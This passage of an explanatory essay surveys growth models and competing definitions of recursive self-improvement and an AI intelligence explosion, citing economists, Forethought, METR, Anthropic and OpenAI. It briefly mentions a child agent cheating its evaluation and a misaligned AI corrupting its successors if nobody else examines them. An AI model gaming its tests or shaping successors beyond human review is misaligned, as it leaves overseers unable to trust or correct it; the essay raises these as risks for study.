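He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. It would become faster than exponential while AI was shortening each round of improvement, then settle into a much steeper exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Rising growth rates would therefore not show that a singularity was coming. Capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would never reach infinity.

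Burtsev finds a similar limit in his model. However much research a company can do at once, the effect of an improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln R/τ, where τ is the length of a development cycle. If R = 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

### Quick scaffold edits and slow training runs

Different ways of improving an AI have very different generation times. Ord's examples range from seconds for designing a better scaffold, through months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the technique that prints the most advanced chips. Testing makes scaffold editing slower than his figure suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds, or about four hours per round. Even at that pace, an agent could complete about 500 rounds in three months.

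Ord nevertheless thinks an agent is very unlikely to take off by rewriting its scaffold alone. The scaffold accounts for only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research, so the gains would soon run out if the base model stayed the same. If the total gain is finite, faster rounds only bring the agent to its limit sooner. The experiments so far fit his view. For example, in the ELITE run that its developers examined in detail, most of the gain came from the first new version.

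Pretraining a better base model, by contrast, can improve every part of the research, but each round takes months. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study AI progress at Forethought, have considered whether AI could shorten training. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a model of the same quality in half the time instead of training a better one. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum as well. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

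Adding AI researchers may not shorten a round of self-improvement. In Jones's model with λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more keeps speeding it up without limit. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of them could do it with today's tools, because they would have to design, install and test one change before they could plan the next. Training runs also include steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra processors allow more runs at once without finishing any one of them sooner.

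Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the "parallelization technology" that lets many researchers work usefully at the same time. If this technology improves as fast as research labour grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

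Copies of one AI can share code, notes and results without years of training, so Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a thousand of them can add to the work of one. A scaffold change that organises teams of agents better could speed up the loop more than a larger gain in the efficiency of one agent, even if the change looks like a minor addition. It would allow every later gain in efficiency to produce more useful research.

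### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past progress gives an estimate of their ratio. In Jones's model, if efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the research effort behind it grew too, the extra effort must have just offset the harder ideas. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two are different quantities. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and r is 1.2.

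Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares published estimates with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He lists work by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
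| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes ratios below 1. Chess programs and image classifiers may also be poor guides to language models.

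Tadepalli's figure comes from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, both in logarithmic units. The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Data on how much less computing power open models need to reach a given score on science questions suggest 1.17, for a ratio of 1.36. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest 0.09, for a ratio of about 0.1.

The low figure leaves out gains that grow with scale, including most of the transformer's advantage, and a loop with fixed computing power could not rely on those gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that other gains might be available to such a loop. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because their computers kept getting bigger. An AI with fixed computing power would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training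 runs.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can already do all the research. In his model, a software-driven explosion can happen only if AI comes to need less computing power to run and takes over more kinds of research task, and both happen fast enough. If AI could do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would speed up research by at most about six times, under his central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, it would have to divide a fixed number of processors among more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

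Tadepalli's central estimate for the second requirement is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. When he drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both requirements held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since his data are weak and come from a period when computing power was growing. The draws are more useful for showing how much the result depends on the speed of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

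Another calculation starts from what AI does for researchers now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that the ratio of growth rates is about 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It concludes that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive by 2026, as an internal survey suggested, the gain per point would be

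4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below the threshold even though the survey very likely exaggerated the benefit. But it is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If each point had raised productivity by 15%, the same 16 points would have raised it more than ninefold.

Ord points out that no such estimate can show whether growth will reach infinity, because each is based on returns over a limited range, and returns may rise or fall later. Most of the central estimates are also close enough to 1 that a small error would change the conclusion.

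### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Researchers need computers to run experiments, and AI cannot produce more computers just by writing better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and training data among the things that might slow a software-driven loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments and other training that did not produce a released model.

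The dispute is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. A lower ρ makes it harder to substitute one for the other. Suppose that ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1. The term L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and the speed approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30 times the current pace, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

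The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. In the same formula, unlimited labour would only double the speed of research if ρ were −1, but would multiply it by about 1,000 if ρ were −0.1. At zero or above, there is no ceiling. Near any ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing, so λ is effectively zero and r falls to 1 − β. Growth must then slow down unless computing power also grows. But a ceiling of 30 would still allow a lot of acceleration first, since research at 30 times the present speed would do ten years' work in four months.

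Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results were inconclusive, ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. One difficulty is that nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. If small models are enough, every gain in efficiency lets a company run more experiments on the same computers. If researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. Finding a new architecture whose advantage appears only at large scale would take an especially large amount of computing power, whereas a small repair to a scaffold needs hardly any beyond what the agent itself uses.

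METR's contest on training a small language model gives some evidence that AI labour runs into limits. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contestants kept finding more. Newer models have since surpassed the ones those agents used, so the point where progress stalls has probably moved. In a note for METR (July 2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

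Computing power can also grow. AI could help design better chips, and income from AI could pay for more factories. A qualitative analysis from Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for one in which it expands chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in each area helps the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other areas led to a singularity within six years.

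These wider loops remove one bottleneck, but each generation takes longer because companies have to build factories and power stations. By Ord's reasoning, they could sustain growth for longer than a software loop, but they couldn't reach infinity unless AI also learned to build those facilities in almost no time.

Companies also share improvements with one another through publications, hiring and products. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can be self-amplifying even when none of its members is. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each passes on enough of its gains to add 0.4 to the other, their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

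### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that ideas usually get harder to find. Even a system that is better equipped than its predecessor may therefore improve more slowly, because the remaining problems are harder.

There is good evidence from other fields that progress gets harder to sustain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Self-improving AI might meet the same difficulty, and Good's argument doesn't rule this out.

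But the same figures do not show that β is too large. Over those 43 years, the density of components on chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so the ratio of the growth rates is about 5. If the researchers had been software whose numbers had risen in proportion to chip density, they would have had far more labour than the harder ideas required. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping an explosion, although the figures do not prove that chips could have caused one, because the researchers would still have needed factories and money.

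*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as improvements need more and more work. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last but provides twice as much AI labour. The next doubling then takes only 75% as long. If each doubling needed 2.5 times as much work, the next would take 25% longer. Thorstad's objection holds only in the second case, and researchers estimate λ/β to find out which case AI research resembles.

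The objection is stronger as a claim about how long acceleration can last. A ratio above 1 today might fall as AI researchers exhaust the easier ideas, start duplicating each other's work or run short of computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth, which the power law gives when r is above 1, a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but say nobody knows at what level of capability. If AI could keep finding new architectures before the old ones ran out of improvements, the bend would come later. Estimates of r from past data can't show whether AI could do this, because people found nearly all the earlier architectures.

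## Which kinds of self-improvement count as an intelligence explosion

The growth models treat an improvement the same whether an AI found it by luck or by understanding. Some writers think ignoring this distinction leaves out what makes the process self-improvement, while others care mainly about whether people still take part. Good's account of machines designing better machines is compatible with all of these views. Most of the current argument is about a newer term, "recursive self-improvement", which names a process that might lead to an explosion or might stall.

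### Improvements that a system works out for itself

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2008) asked SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, for a simulation in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and rely on an outside measure of fitness. The agents had to work out for themselves how to improve, so he also ruled out any that receive outside information on how to do it.

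The best argument for Mahoney's rule is that the designer of a genetic algorithm supplies the knowledge of what counts as better. If agents can improve only as far as their designers can measure, they may never get far beyond the designers. Mahoney also reasoned that if human-level machines can improve themselves, much simpler agents in a simple world should be able to as well. If nobody could build the simpler agents, he saw little reason to think that people were close to building human-level machines that improve themselves.

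Stuart Armstrong proposed what he called a crude model of recursive self-improvement. When someone complained that it broke the rule, he replied that "figuring out for themselves" was not clearly defined. Mahoney's answer, *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), quotes this reply. Armstrong thought there were already examples of very simple agents improving themselves without evolution, and rough ways to measure intelligence above the human level. Nobody had connected the two by showing this kind of self-improvement in anything as intelligent as a person.

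Mahoney then made his rule more exact by requiring that a parent have sole authority to judge its children. The criterion now depended on who judged the result rather than where the change came from, so random changes were allowed. In one of his examples, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies.

Mahoney found problems with his own examples. A child agent might cheat, and once the agents played perfect chess, chess results would no longer reveal a better one. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People infer it from many failed attempts, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly better than everyone who failed. Mahoney also claimed that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. That seems too strong, since multiplying two large primes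 is far easier than recovering them from the product. However, such puzzles test only one narrow ability.

Genewein and colleagues call the same difficulty in current systems the "Evaluation Problem". Self-improvement may stall or degenerate if people cannot scale up good feedback as quickly as the AI's abilities grow. They treat this as an obstacle that a self-improving system may face, not as part of the definition.

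Mahoney also listed the argument that self-improvement is impossible because a machine cannot produce one of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one that takes a longer program to describe. Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number each time. The series of copies never ends, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so some machine must eventually produce a more complex one. Thomas McCabe (2008), in another *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed but thought complexity was the wrong measure, since a billion identical computers are hardly more complex than one in this sense but can do vastly more work.

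In September Mahoney tried again with a list of examples, which Denis (2008) reproduces in *Re: A model of RSI*. Mahoney was willing to count books on how to write books and the use of computers to design faster computers, but he excluded machine learning, education, evolution and economic development. In his view, a self-improving agent must know its goal, be able to test its own progress, and use no information that was unavailable at the start.

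The ban on new information is hard to defend because it would exclude a laboratory of brilliant scientists, human or artificial, as soon as they learned something from an experiment. Authority over the test is a better criterion because most current systems lack it.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses a more practical criterion for what it calls recursive self-design. An AI must propose changes to a system it can inspect, feedback must influence which versions survive, and those versions must be usable as starting points for later rounds. Like Mahoney's first rule, this criterion excludes random changes, but it allows an outside test. The Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets this standard. Li and colleagues consider a changed number of retries weak evidence of self-design and a new editing tool stronger evidence, because the tool changes how the agent works.

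### Growth as the test

In Forethought's paper on explosion dynamics, Toby Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to nearly everything in this dispute. He uses the term whether people do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether progress explodes or soon fizzles out. He asks separately how fast capability grows.

The main reason to define an explosion by its growth is that many of the dangers depend on speed. Ord points out that rapid progress in capabilities could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A head start of a few months would also give a company a larger lead in capabilities over its rivals. These dangers could arise whether the improvements came from insight or from many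 blind trials.

A definition of this kind has to specify what sort of growth is enough. For Tadepalli, a software intelligence explosion requires the growth rate g to keep rising in proportion as the technology level A rises. In symbols, the quantity

d ln g / d ln A

must stay above some positive number as A grows without limit. This excludes a temporary acceleration. In the power-law model the quantity equals r − 1, so the condition is simply that r is above 1.

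Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a finite date is harder to classify. Ord considers one such case, dA/dt = A ln A. If A starts at 10, it is about 523 after one unit of time and about 24.5 million after two. Here g equals ln A, so Tadepalli's quantity is 1/ln A, which shrinks towards zero. Tadepalli's definition would therefore exclude this process, even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. The problem does not arise in Tadepalli's own model, where sustained acceleration always leads to a singularity.

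A tenfold speed-up that leaves the shape of the curve unchanged would also fail Tadepalli's test, although Ord considers it dangerous. If we define an explosion by growth because speed is dangerous, the mathematical definition leaves out some of the events that matter.

### Whether people must have left the loop

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which is a much weaker claim. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

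OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of it in its systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes progress towards "full RSI", while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

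The Associated Press found the same split among researchers in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described the autonomous kind, in which each version of an AI designs the next.

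*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Yudkowsky used "weak" and "strong" to distinguish whether the improver itself gets better, regardless of whether people are part of it. A company whose researchers become more productive with each new model is strongly self-improving in his sense but only weakly recursive in the post's.

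There is a good argument for making autonomy the test. As long as people must do some of the work, that work limits the whole process, however fast the AI is. Autonomy also matters for control. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt all of its successors, and this would be easier if nobody else examined them.

But AI could transform research while people are still involved. Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, while 100-person companies do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 people. By Anthropic's definition, AI development in that future would not be recursive self-improvement, although the company worries about this outcome too. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs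 its own successors. They also say that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, so outsiders could not easily tell when people were no longer involved.

### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. It could be one trained model, a group of agents running on that model, or a company, including its staff and computers. A company is already improving itself with AI's help, whereas a model is in most cases helping to build a different model that will replace it.

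Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by using "self" to mean only that the process acts on itself. They distinguish three ways this can happen, by analogy with human evolution. In genetic self-improvement, AI produces better code and designs for AI systems. In memetic self-improvement, it produces reusable data, such as proofs, tools and notes, which can also train the next model. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess in this way without any change to its design. In cooperative self-improvement, agents specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation. Humans also depend on specialisation. Even with plenty of books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

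An AI could therefore improve itself greatly without redesigning anything. Mahoney would have excluded AlphaZero's learning, along with the rest of machine learning, even though AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which is close to his chess example.

Salvaggio's larger criticism is that a closed loop may degrade, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks up into noise. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to settle on the same ideas, so they need varied input. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled the research questions of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 without seeing the papers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not change course when an approach had clearly failed.

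That is a serious problem for a group of agents working alone. It is less serious for a company, where people can redirect the agents and experiments can produce unexpected results. Salvaggio also notes that recent gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, which do not include choosing a research question.

### What the growth is a growth of

A definition based on growth requires a measurable quantity, and "intelligence" has no agreed unit, so many of the economic models track efficiency instead. Ord observes that these models describe an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", and not strictly an intelligence explosion. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. He regards these models as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

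Even when people agree on which systems are better, the shape of the progress can depend on the scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its progress on the Elo scale is a straight line. But its odds against an opponent of fixed strength are multiplied each year by

10^(50/400) ≈ 1.33

so on that scale it improves exponentially, by 33% a year. Neither description is wrong, and a chart of either one alone could mislead.

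The choice of scale affects some definitions more than others. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so changing the scale can create or remove an acceleration. But if A goes to infinity on a finite date, its logarithm does so on the same date. Ord concludes that the test for a singularity gives the same result on any two scales where unlimited growth on one implies unlimited growth on the other.

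Some scales do not have this relationship. A system that fails on one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure. At one failure in a hundred, the figure is a hundred, and with no failures it is infinite. On the reliability scale, the same improvement is only a rise from 90% to 100%. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, one that exists only because of how people chose to measure. METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

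An efficiency explosion could also end with AI still less capable than people in some respects. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce good judgement in fields where no program can rate the answers.

Comparing how long progress takes avoids part of the problem. If AI lets a company do in one year what would otherwise have taken two, that is true on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. METR's estimate for Anthropic is less secure in this respect because it compares recent progress with progress in an earlier period, when the models had lower scores. The estimate depends on whether a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at both levels.

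### Four cases

The table applies the three criteria to two kinds of system from earlier sections, to a company like Anthropic, and to an AI that makes one very successful change.

| Case | Does it work out its own improvements? | Does growth keep accelerating? | Have people left the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that evolves its scaffold | Partly, since people chose the test | Not in experiments so far | During a run, but people set it up |
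| A working Gödel machine | Yes, by proof | Only if useful rewrites keep coming faster | Yes, once it is running |
| A company whose progress doubles in speed with AI help | Only if the company is the "self" | One doubling cannot show this | No |
| A single tenfold redesign by an AI, with no sequel | Yes, if the AI reasoned its way to it | No | Possibly |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* would also classify the coding agent by whether its changes affect how it makes later ones. There is some evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine that they do. Li and colleagues point out that 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. That makes the process recursive, but it doesn't show that the gains accelerate.

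The Gödel machine is the purest example of deliberate redesign, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to illustrate a system that improves its own means of improvement. But the machine might run for centuries without finding a useful proof, in which case it would meet the criteria of mechanism and autonomy without producing an intelligence explosion. Mahoney's first message might exclude even this machine, because its designers choose its goal. His later version requires only that the agent know its goal.

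If a company doubles its speed and then stays at that speed, it reaches each point in half the time, but Tadepalli would not call this an explosion. Ord would call it recursive self-improvement but not explosive growth. Anthropic would not call it recursive self-improvement while people direct the work.

The single redesign would deliver roughly fifteen months of progress at once, at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. It would count as an intelligence explosion if the definition required only a large, sudden rise, but not if that rise had to feed further rises. The second definition is closer to Good's, because he imagined a process that could repeat.

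### Disagreements about words and about the future

Thickstun and Aguirre could agree about which tasks AI does at Anthropic and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. That part of their disagreement is about what the term means, as is most of the difference between OpenAI's "early signs" and Anthropic's "not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests using the longer name "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case and specifying how much people do and at which steps.

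Thickstun and Aguirre also disagree about how close AI is to big creative leaps in designing new AI, which future events can settle. Thickstun said that experiments in which AI trains new AI had brought minor improvements but no such leaps, while Aguirre thought companies were now much closer to them. If an AI proposed a new architecture and later models adopted it because it worked much better, that would support Aguirre.

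Mahoney's criterion can also be tested. If a system cannot get far beyond a test that someone else supplies, agents that evolve against human benchmarks should stop gaining general ability soon after they master those benchmarks. If they kept improving on unfamiliar work, whether the judge is inside or outside the system would matter less than he thought. Salvaggio's microphone comparison could be tested similarly, by comparing isolated agents with agents that receive a steady supply of new data and human criticism.

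The autonomy criterion matters most if human judgement is the bottleneck. In that case, progress would approach a limit once everything else was automated, and would speed up again once AI could also choose the problems. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It picked 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and had another Claude model compare the person's choice with what Claude would have done next. The second model preferred Claude's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the sample includes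 only moments when the person did badly.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a stricter condition. He told Live Science, for *Could AI ever build itself?*, that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Used as a definition, this would exclude any explosion that came from software alone. It can also be read as a prediction that self-improvement through software alone will run out of gains while people still control the chips, which is the same issue as the dispute over computing power.

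The choice of definition can also affect policy. *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, since companies also rely on AI for safety research. A rule against "recursive self-improvement" in Ord's broad sense would prohibit much of AI companies' daily work, while one using Anthropic's definition would not yet apply to anyone.
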